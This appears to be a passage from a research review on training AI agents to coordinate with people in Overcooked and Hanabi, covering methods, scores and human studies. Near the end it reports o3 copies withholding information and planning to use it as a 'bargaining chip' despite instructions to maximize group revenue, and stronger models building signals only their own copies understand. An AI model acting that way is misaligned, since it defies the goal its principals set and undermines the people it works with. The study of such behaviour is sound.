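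Hidden-utility self-play makes an agent's behaviour more compatible with people whose goals differ from the official score, but it doesn't align the agent's goal with theirs. The agent is still rewarded for the score. It helps a tomato lover because a finished tomato soup earns points, and it has no reason to respect a preference that earns none. It would still take over the difficult deliveries from the cook who wants to learn to run the kitchen herself. In an assistance game, her private reward would be the agent's reward too.

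*Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Bansal et al., 2024) builds simulated partners from known biases in human judgement. A co-author's project page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives three examples: favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, clinging to a first estimate, and weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. An agent trained with these partners did better in Overcooked than agents whose training partners lacked such biases. The approach takes its knowledge of people from psychology instead of recordings of the game, and assumes that biases found in other settings also affect how people play Overcooked.

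### Changing the kitchen

Carroll's group had suspected that an agent trained in many kitchens might learn more general habits, even through self-play. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the idea. Their agent has only its own copy as a partner, but the task m changes from game to game. It maximizes

E[ J(A, A; m) ], with m drawn at random from a large set of tasks

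Jha and colleagues first used a small grid on which two agents must move to different green squares. If the squares never move, one self-play pair can learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another may learn the opposite. A Fictitious Co-Play agent can handle both arrangements but fails when the squares shift. Jha and colleagues trained an agent on games in which the squares and starting positions changed every time. It scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955.

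For Overcooked, a program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five original layouts, places the pots, ingredients and counters at random, and makes sure a soup can be made. The agent trained for 3 billion steps. When playing with people, it outscored agents trained with populations of partners, and participants rated it above all the other agents in the study.

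A habit tied to one counter is useless in the next kitchen, so training on varied tasks favours habits that work everywhere, which people are assumed to share. But arbitrary habits can also work everywhere, such as "always circle clockwise" on any ring, or "meet at the upper goal" wherever the two goals are placed.

Zhang and colleagues found private conventions of this kind. In their foraging task, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with varied goal positions did well with new positions but much worse with partners from other training runs. Agents trained separately across many Overcooked kitchens also differed in which way they moved around the ring-shaped kitchen. From one corner, some tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

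Zhang's group used this disagreement as a source of training partners. Their method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, has two stages:

1. Several agents learn separately by self-play, each across a wide range of kitchens. The researchers save early, middle and late versions of six of them as a pool P.
2. A new agent learns to play with partners B from this pool, again across many kitchens. It maximizes E[ J(A, B; m) ], where both the partner and the kitchen vary.

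Jha's group had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the new agent a second task, which is to predict the next state of the kitchen. The network condenses everything it has seen so far into a list of numbers z. From z and its own action aₜ, it assigns a probability p to each possible next state. The prediction loss is

L = E[ −log p(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ) ]

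The loss is 0.11 if the network gave the actual next state a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. The next state includes the partner's new position and whatever the partner has just picked up or put down, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner. The full objective is E[ J(A, B; m) ] − λL, where λ sets the weight of the prediction loss L. Agents trained without the prediction task did clearly worse with partners from other runs.

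The trained agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation in the ring-shaped kitchen, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a skilled partner, it usually drops its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and leaves the partner to fill the rest. With a beginner, it tends to go to the upper pot instead, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

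Seventy-three people then played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each played one game with each of six kinds of agent in random order. The new agent scored significantly more on average than all the others, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained across kitchens by self-play alone. People rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained only in the kitchen where they were tested.

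Those two kitchens were somewhat familiar, because the program that generates training kitchens takes its walls from the original layouts. The study with people included no agent trained on human recordings, so it can't show whether such data would have helped. It also left out the state-blocking agent, which outscored its rivals in a separate study with people. Varying the task also requires a program that can produce solvable new tasks, which is easy for a grid kitchen but harder for many real jobs.

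### What the designer still has to know

None of these methods uses recordings, but all of them need information from the designer, and they make different bets about people:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The game's symmetries | They don't share arbitrary codes based on labels |
| Off-Belief Learning | A starting policy and an order of moves | They give hints for the facts and reason from there |
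| Fictitious Co-Play | The official reward | They play like some self-play agent, skilled or not |
| Hidden-utility self-play | A list of events that people may care about | They have fixed preferences and don't adapt |
| Cross-environment training | A supply of solvable tasks | They have habits that also work in other tasks |

A longer version of the X/Y game shows how much it can matter whether the designer knows what people usually do. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each person sticks to one convention, which is Y for 80% of people. An agent trained equally with X and Y partners can learn to copy its partner's last choice. Its first choice is a guess, so it averages 5 points in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 95. If the agent were also designed to open with Y because most people use it, it would average 98. An agent that played Y every round, whatever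 its partner did, would average only 80.

The same 3 points would matter far more in a single round, where the agent cannot make up for a bad guess. Training without human data is therefore riskier for Hanabi than for Overcooked, because in Hanabi the agent may never find out what a hint meant.

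## What do recordings of human play add?

Recordings can teach an agent things that the rules leave open, such as which hint people use for a playable card. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, but a clone can predict people well and still play badly, as Laidlaw's clones of Minecraft builders did.

### How a copy goes astray

A clone learns only from situations that people got into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a single mistake can put the clone in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Suppose a clone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step of a 400-step game. On average, it wastes 0.4 steps if it recovers at once, but about 70 if it never recovers. If it never recovers in a game twice as long, it wastes about 250. In the worst case, the loss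 grows with the square of the game's length.

In DAgger, the 2010 paper's remedy, the clone plays, an expert says what to do in each situation it reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the loss then grows only in proportion to the game's length. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no method can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even with access to the expert during training. DAgger helps most when a player can recover from mistakes, and Hanabi players can't regain a lost life. It also needs people to say what they would do in the clone's games, which old recordings can't provide.

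Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a model to imitate Hanabi players, using about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The people in those games averaged 15.88 points. The model's top prediction matched the human move 63.6% of the time. When two copies of the model played together and chose moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, they averaged only 8.81 points. They made unlikely moves that ruined games, and some of the bad moves came from the recordings. When the copies always chose the most likely move, they averaged 19.72 points, more than the people in the recordings.

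### Points with a penalty

Jacob and colleagues keep the clone but correct its choices by calculating how many points each move should earn. Laidlaw's group later used this method, piKL, to model Minecraft builders. Let C(a) be the probability that the clone gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the points the team can expect after it. The method looks for the policy A that maximizes

Σₐ A(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(A ‖ C)

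where D(A ‖ C) = Σₐ A(a) · log( A(a) / C(a) )

The first term is the expected score. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how surprising the agent's choices would be to someone who expected the clone's. It is zero if the two policies agree exactly, and large if the agent often picks moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets how many points a given amount of surprise costs. The best policy is then

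A(a) ∝ C(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

The table shows how often the agent would make each of three moves in an invented Hanabi position:

| Move | Expected points | Very large λ | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hint | 10 | 80% | 87% | 98% | 35% | 0% |
| Odd hint | 10.5 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 65% | 100% |
| Reckless play | 4 | 19% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a very large λ, the agent plays just like the clone, including its blunders. With λ near 0, it ignores human habits and gives the unusual hint for an extra half point, which it will get only if the partner understands the hint. At λ = 1, it avoids the reckless play, which would lose six points, but still gives the usual hint.

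To estimate Q in Hanabi, the program guesses at the hidden cards, tries each legal move and lets the clone finish the game for both players. It simulates 10,000 such games per turn. The results for several values of λ were:

| Weight of the penalty | Human moves predicted | Score of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| λ = 10 | about 64% | 15.23 |
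| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 |

At λ = 10, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicts human play as well as the clone does and scores close to the human average. A light penalty for departing from the clone also works better than no penalty, because each copy of the agent assumes that its partner plays like the clone, and the penalty keeps that assumption roughly true. However, no people played with these agents.

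### A Hanabi partner in three steps

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built on piKL to make a partner for people. They wanted to improve on the plain best response to a clone, which may learn to exploit the clone's quirks. Their own best response averaged 23.19 with the clone, a suspiciously high score with a partner that averaged only 19.72 with itself. The new method has three steps:

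1. *Model players of different skill.* The researchers generate 250,000 games in which each player uses piKL search with its own λ, drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10. A low λ gives a stronger player, and a high λ gives one closer to the clone. A new network learns to imitate all of them and takes the approximate λ as an input. The penalty always refers to the original clone, so the simulated players keep human conventions.
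2. *Learn to play with them.* The agent trains by reinforcement learning with these partners, whose λ changes from game to game. It picks the action with the highest Q(a) + 0.1 · log C(a). If people make one move 60% of the time and another 1% of the time, the rare move must be worth about 0.4 points more.
3. *Check each move.* In real games, the agent simulates 5,000 continuations per turn, with a penalty (λ = 2) for departing from the policy it learned in step 2. This mainly prevents disasters when a person does something that never came up in training.

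The first step used 500 graphics processors for 42 hours, and it seems to cover a narrower range of skill than Hu's group intended. When paired with copies of themselves, the simulated players average from 21.81 points at λ = 10 to 22.66 at λ = 1, far above the 15.88 of the recorded games, so the agent probably had little practice with beginners.

### Experts and agents among strangers

For the main test, the group recruited 56 people through board-game forums, social media and two chat channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each played one game with the new agent, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat, everyone had a random username, and the agents paused before difficult moves so that their speed would not give them away. The average scores, with participants rating their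 own skill, were:

| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediates | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents outscored the human experts overall. The new agent's lead was 2.64 points, and the standard errors of the two averages were 1.28 and 1.47. If the games were independent, the lead would have a standard error of about 1.95, so chance could explain it. A comparison within each participant might be more precise. The result also depends on the participants' mix of skill levels. With equal numbers of experts and intermediates, the human experts and the new agent would have tied at about 18.9.

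Experts did best with other experts, probably because they know the same few sets of conventions. Hu and colleagues add that advanced players rarely choose the basic two-player game and usually play with people they know, so the experts had little practice at this task. The difference between the two agents was not significant. The researchers couldn't recruit enough people to determine whether the agents differed or to test the three steps separately.

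A second study tested whether the new agent worked better than the plain best response with strong players. Experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knew which one they had, and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with the new agent and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response. They reached a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the plain best response. Both differences favour the new agent, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The evidence that using recordings produces a good Hanabi partner is therefore stronger than the evidence that the extra steps improve on the plain best response.

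### A space of partner styles

Overcooked researchers have far fewer recordings, and a single clone blends the styles of everyone recorded. If half the cooks went clockwise and half anticlockwise, the clone might choose a direction at random on every trip, which few people would do. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore model a range of partners in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, uses a *variational autoencoder*, which has two networks. The encoder condenses a recorded game into 16 numbers, z, which describe the player's style. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far.

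Training rewards accurate predictions, and a KL penalty keeps the values of z close to a bell curve centred on zero. A random draw from that curve then gives a plausible new player, who may combine the habits of several recorded ones. If P_z is the partner with style z, the agent maximizes

E[ J(A, P_z) ], with a new z drawn for each game

The recordings can come from people or simulated agents, and a *human-adaptive* version uses both. It learns the range of styles from 100,000 simulated games, then adjusts the decoder with a few human recordings. It draws training partners from around the average z of the human recordings.

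Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The researchers had Carroll's 15 human recordings for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones of about 400 timesteps each for the new kitchen. The "varied pool" comes from a method that rewards simulated partners for differing from each other. Seven of the agents scored as follows:

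| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, learned from that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Varied pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, learned from the varied pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, learned from human recordings | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Human-adaptive GAMMA, the most elaborate method, came first in both kitchens. In the new kitchen, however, the simplest method, training a best response to a clone built from 38 short recordings, did about as well, and GAMMA's lead over it was not significant (p = 0.43). The clone-trained agent also beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse's group had found. But Liang's Fictitious Co-Play pool had only 24 saved policies, a quarter as many as Strouse's, and Strouse's clone was trained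 on far fewer recordings than Liang's.

GAMMA can't make up for what its data lack. Liang and colleagues also tried a pool in which no simulated partner used tomatoes. The GAMMA agent based on it scored 34.7 in the new kitchen, little better than the 27.1 scored by an agent trained directly with the pool. Having too few human recordings can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests, the researchers had only 11 recordings for training in the new kitchen. The agent scored 103.8 with people when they used the recordings to adjust only the decoder, but 34.1 when they adjusted the encoder too. Stronger regularization largely fixed the problem in simulation.

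### Searching for difficult partners

Random draws spend much of the training on partners that the agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add a second network, the adversary, which searches the range of styles for partners that the agent handles badly. It can't simply look for the lowest score. When the researchers tried that, it found partners that stood still in a corner. Their method, GOAT, instead makes the adversary maximize

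regret(z) = J(P_z, P_z) − J(A, P_z)

Regret is the gap between what a partner earns with its own copy and what it earns with the agent. Two idle partners earn nothing together, so an idle partner's regret can't be above zero. A cook who earns 100 with a copy but 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, and the adversary keeps choosing similar cooks until the agent has learned to work with them. The decoder stays fixed, so the adversary can choose among cooperative styles but can't teach a partner to sabotage the game. In some earlier methods, simulated partners learned a secret "handshake" and stopped cooperating with anyone who failed it.

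Selecting partners by regret can still overlook people who need help. Suppose a beginner earns 20 points with a copy of herself and 30 with the agent, but could earn 60 with the best possible partner for her. Her regret is 20 − 30 = −10, so the adversary's objective doesn't favor choosing her, even though the agent could improve her score by up to 30 points.

Forty people tested GOAT and five other agents in the same two kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best agent, a GAMMA agent trained on simulated play. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both agents were close to the best possible score there, but in the earlier study, human-adaptive GAMMA had scored 12% more in that kitchen than the version trained on simulated play.

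The published p-values in both studies call for some caution because they go down to 10⁻¹⁸¹ for GOAT and 10⁻¹¹³ for GAMMA, far lower than one score per person could plausibly produce. The tests probably treat many related measurements as independent. GOAT learned its styles from simulated agents, but the GOAT study did not compare it with human-adaptive GAMMA, so we can't tell whether a better search makes human recordings unnecessary.

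### How much data, and whose?

| Method | Human data | Whose play it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Kantack's Hanabi agent | 376 decisions | The designer's own |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | 15 or 38 games per kitchen | A small group of recorded players, plus simulated agents |
| Hu's three-step agent | About 235,000 games | Players on one website, few of them experts |
| GOAT | None | Simulated agents |

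*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) uses the smallest data set in the table, 376 of Kantack's own Hanabi decisions. Kantack's program rates each move on 12 features, such as the chance that a card is playable, and gives each feature a weight. One set of weights reproduced 64% of the decisions. Kantack then searched for the weights that scored best when playing with this clone. The resulting agent discarded more, which left its partner free to discard less, and put much more weight on helping the partner play the right cards. It averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never met, about four more than an Off-Belief Learning agent. The 64% may overstate the clone's accuracy because the weights were fitted to the same decisions. The method needed so little data only because Kantack and other Hanabi players had already decided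 which features matter.

A penalty for departing from human play favours moves that are common in the recordings. If the clone gives one move a 99% chance and another 1%, at λ = 1 the rare move must be worth 4.6 points more for the agent to make it as often as the common one. The penalty prevents eccentric hints, but it also slows the agent's response to someone with unusual habits, unless the clone can recognize those habits from earlier moves. Hu and colleagues suspect that their agents did worse with experts partly because experts tend to play on other websites. They propose a penalty that adapts to each player over repeated games.

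An agent can also try to recognize its partner's style during play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts simulated partners into a few types and trains an agent to respond to each. During a game, the agent predicts the person's next move under every type and responds to the type whose predictions have been most accurate, switching if the person's play changes. In a study with 119 people, it scored significantly more than a GAMMA agent. But the researchers acknowledge that it generalizes only to people who play like its training partners; it responds to anyone else as if they were the nearest type.

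The people in the tests may also differ from those who will use such agents. Liang and colleagues hope their work will lead to robots that assist elderly or disabled people, but only 6% of their participants were 49 or older.

Whether recordings still help in Overcooked is unclear, because the newest methods that use no human data have not been compared with the strongest methods that do. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports higher scores than GAMMA when playing with people, but does not list GAMMA's human-adaptive version among the methods compared. Zhang and colleagues tested neither GAMMA nor GOAT. The case for recordings is stronger in Hanabi. Hu's group reports that agents trained without human data score around 16 when paired with a clone of human players, while the group's own two agents score around 23. That test favours agents that trained with such a clone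 or a similar model, but seven points is a large gap.

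## Do general-purpose language models already play well with people?

Hu's group needed about 235,000 recorded games to teach an agent what people mean by a Hanabi hint. A large language model, which is trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, has learned a great deal about people from their writing, possibly including many of their habits, before it plays its first game. Unlike an agent trained only on rewards, it can also read written conventions, such as the H-group rules.

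### What hints and habits tell people

Human Hanabi players get far more from a hint than its literal content, as Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, show by calculation. For every card that a person played, they worked out the exact chance of failure given only the visible cards and the literal hints. Suppose the hints leave eight unseen cards that the card could equally well be, and three of them fit on the stacks. The literal chance of failure is then 5/8. The *convention gap* compares such chances with what happened:

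gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

In 9,017 plays by people paired with each other on the website hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. Of these plays, 5.3% failed, but 15.6% would have failed if the players had always chosen the card that looked safest on the literal evidence.

A partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap, so the gap doesn't prove that partners share a code. But the gap does depend on the partner. In older games between people and three rule-based agents, people's plays looked about equally risky with all three if the hints were taken literally. Yet 34.4% of those plays failed with the agent that ignored what its hints would lead people to do, compared with 14.4% with the better of the two agents that considered it.

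Language models have learned about some human habits but don't always act on them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players succeeded if they picked the same answer without communicating. The models matched each other about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on shared culture. Extra reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list.

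When the researchers asked the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models scored as well as people or better. So they seem to have the knowledge but need to be prompted to use it. However, the score measures how often models agree with other models, not how often they choose what people choose.

### From adviser to player

In 2023, Hu and Sadigh introduced InstructRL, an early approach in which a language model steered an agent towards simple hint conventions as the agent learned Hanabi by reinforcement learning.

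In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, choose the moves itself from written descriptions of each situation, and paired it with their human proxies. In two-player Hanabi it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 with a description of the H-group conventions. The median was zero in both cases, so the team lost all its lives in at least half of the games. Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.04. With three players, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, slightly more than any of the trained agents in that test, which did not include Off-Belief Learning. DeepSeek-R1's figures come from only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

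Newer models still have difficulty choosing every small step. *NestRL* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.1 plays Overcooked by choosing among ready-made skills, such as chopping or delivering. When models had to choose each movement instead, they often failed even at tasks one cook can do alone.

### A player written as a program

Chirra and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write a program that plays the game. Their *coding agents* combine a language model with ordinary programming tools and work as follows:

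1. The model receives the rules, a list of what each player can see and do, and a template for the program. It has no access to the internet or to the game's source code.
2. It writes a policy and tests it with a copy of itself.
3. It studies the results, revises the program, and records in a logbook why it kept or rejected each change.
4. After two hours at most, it submits the version that it expects to work best with strangers. During the test games, the program plays without consulting the model.

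The model is told to write a program that scores highly with independently written partners, but it gets feedback only from self-play, so it has to judge which habits those partners would share. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several imaginary partners, including some that worked at half speed, and tested its program with them. Each run starts from scratch with a differently worded prompt, so identical instructions can't explain any agreement between the programs.

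In Overcooked V2 the required recipe changes, and delivering the wrong dish costs 20 points. The six kitchens pose three kinds of problem. In the "Demo Cook" kitchens, one cook sees the order and the other must infer it from the ingredients that the first one handles. In "Grounded Coordination", a cook can pay 5 points to press a button that displays the order. In "Test-time" kitchens, the cooks must work out a signal during the game, using the points from each delivery to check whether they understood it. The table shows average scores between separate runs of the same method:

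| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The largest gains came in the Test-time kitchens, where habits learned beforehand are not enough. One of Fable's programs tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, for instance that standing on the left means the first recipe, or that the partner is not signalling at all. After each delivery, it gives more weight to the explanations that fit. Another program signals by placing objects on a counter. If the cook does nothing for 20 steps or starts the wrong dish, the program tries a different arrangement, up to four times per game. Such programs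 adjust to a partner, but only within the possibilities that the model wrote into them.

Programs written by models from different companies also work together, and OpenAI's Astra and Fable make the best pair. Most of the improvement seems to come from the models themselves. Astra's program beat the strongest trained method in nine of ten game settings even when Astra had to write it in one attempt, without testing it. Weaker models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, did much worse.

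Chirra's group also tested the card game Yokai, in which players secretly look at cards and move them until each colour forms one connected group. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, programs from separate Fable runs averaged 6.9 points with each other, while Other-Play scored zero. In an earlier study, pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games, but neither average shows how well a person and a program would play together.

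### Did the models already know the answers?

The models might have seen discussions of these benchmarks during training, so the researchers questioned the models about them. Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe their coordination problems, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all six. The two Claude models in this test named all six kitchens, but no model could draw any of them exactly. In two new kitchens that the researchers designed, ordinary self-play agents scored 90 and 80 with copies of themselves but only 31 and 36 with agents from other runs. Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 with programs from its other runs.

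This makes it unlikely that the models were reciting memorized solutions, but it doesn't rule out broader prior knowledge. Astra and Fable probably learned from much of the same human writing, and Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help their programs agree. Such knowledge would help an agent work with people, as long as it reflects what people do and not just what models tend to assume about them.

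### Four kinds of partner in Hanabi

The Hanabi experiments distinguish these possibilities better because the researchers paired each agent with four kinds of partner, including bots trained on human games and the Will-Hanabi bot. Members of the Hanabi community wrote Will-Hanabi, and the researchers set it to follow Level 1 of the H-group conventions. Only some of the coding agents received the text of those conventions.

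| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with an entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable, without conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Astra, without conventions | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
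| Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The entropy bonus in the first row rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random during training, which discourages arbitrary codes. Agents from separate runs then agree almost perfectly, but they score only 4.41 with the convention-following bot. Fable's programs with the conventions score more than four times as much with that bot, yet a developer who looked only at scores between AIs would choose the agents trained with the entropy bonus.

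Fable does fairly well with the convention-following bot even without the text, perhaps because it already knew the conventions. In a separate test, it earned 86% of the available points for recalling them but only 69% for applying them to worked examples. The text helps most with moves that players wouldn't think of from the rules alone. In a *finesse*, a player hints at a card that can't be played yet, and the next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it. In three-player games, Astra's programs without the conventions almost never attempted a finesse and never completed one. With the conventions, they attempted one in 43% of the possible cases and completed one in 32%. The convention-following bot completed one in 48%.

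The text of the conventions had no consistent effect on scores with the bots trained on human games. It lowered the scores of Fable and Claude Opus 5 by about a point each and raised those of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol by about the same amount. Those bots learned from people who use H-group conventions, but Dizdarević and colleagues note that players often mix and adapt the techniques within a game. An agent that strictly follows the first level is therefore better suited to a partner who has agreed to do the same than to the average player on the website. A weaker model may be unable to follow the conventions that strictly. Luna's score with a copy of itself fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it received them.

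### Combining a program with practice

The programs score three or four points less with their own copies than trained Hanabi agents do. Chirra's group suspects that it is hard to write explicit code for everything that a long history of hints and plays implies. A neural network with memory can learn this through practice, but ordinary training gives it no way to follow a written rule. The hybrid method therefore trains a network A by self-play and rewards it for agreeing with the program. It maximizes

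J(A, A) + λ · E[ log A(c | τ) ]

τ is everything the player has seen and done so far, c is the move the program would make, and A(c | τ) is the probability that the network makes the same move. The logarithm is 0 if the network is certain to make that move and about −4.6 if the probability is only 1%. The weight λ is 0.2, so the network can still depart from the program when it learns through practice that another move is better.

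The program plays the same role as the human clone in piKL, which kept a stronger player close to human habits. But the program comes from a rulebook that people wrote, and it needs no recorded games. The hybrid agents do well with all four kinds of partner. They score 21.97 with the convention-following bot, more than the 21.05 that bot scores with a copy of itself.

Every partner in these experiments was a program, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in real settings. The convention-following bot remembers every rule and never plays carelessly, but a person who has half forgotten what a hint means may break the convention just when the agent relies on it. The bots trained on human games score 23.80 with copies of themselves in this study, while Dizdarević's group reported 22.55 and 22.97 for its two-player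 bots, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

### Does a stronger model make a better partner?

Depending on its objective, a stronger model can write an agent that cooperates better with unfamiliar partners or one that coordinates mainly with its own copies. Chirra's group changed the models' objective in Overcooked V2 to earning as many points as possible in self-play and kept everything else the same. Stronger models then scored higher with their own copies, but the gap between that score and their score with other runs also grew, because they were better at finding signals that only a copy would understand. When asked to suit unfamiliar partners, the stronger models did that better too. A company that asks its best model only for the highest score may therefore get an agent that works better with its own copies than with other partners.

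The Overcooked programs at least tried to earn the shared reward. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether language models help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each work on tasks that need information held by the others. Sending information is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Each agent is instructed to maximize the group's total revenue, but its own revenue depends only on the tasks it completes. The game is a common-payoff game only if the agents adopt the goal in their instructions.

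To find out why groups failed, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system makes all the requests, agents only have to answer them. When the system answers all requests, agents only have to ask for what they need and submit their work. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a share of what perfect play achieves, for four of the eight models:

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
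|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it performed almost perfectly when the system supplied the answers. Its written reasoning suggests that it treated information as something to trade. 39% of its private notes included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 wrote nothing similar. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of the reward for a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

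Withholding explains o3-mini's result less well. When its copies made their own requests, it answered 95% of them, so something about the automated requests may have disrupted its responses. Yadav and colleagues also found no relation between a model's general ability and its group's output (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), but with eight models only a very strong relation would have been detectable. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have closed much of a similar gap on the programming tasks in CooperBench. The study involved no people, but if a model treated a human colleague as o3 treated its copies, the problem would be its goals, and a shared convention wouldn't fix that.

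### What happens when people join in

Two studies from early 2026 paired people with OpenAI models in games where a *director* describes a picture and a *matcher* has to find it among several similar ones. The pictures have no obvious names, so partners usually begin with long descriptions and gradually settle on short labels.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 human pairs, 39 mixed pairs and 18 AI pairs using pictures of 12 baskets, with free chat over four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. The model shortened its descriptions about as fast as human directors did, but it reused less and less of its earlier wording, so the person probably lost the labels that had worked before. When a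 person described the baskets to the model, accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning to speed up its replies, which may have hurt its performance.

For *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Partners took turns as director over 50 rounds and saw after each round whether the matcher had chosen correctly. The first experiment, with 109 students and GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, gave these results:

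| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Both kinds of matched pair ended above 90%, but the mixed pairs finished well below that. People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described the shapes or mixed the two. Directors generally reused more of a description's wording after it succeeded, except when GPT-5 was directing a human matcher. In that case, its wording seemed to depend little on whether the person had understood.

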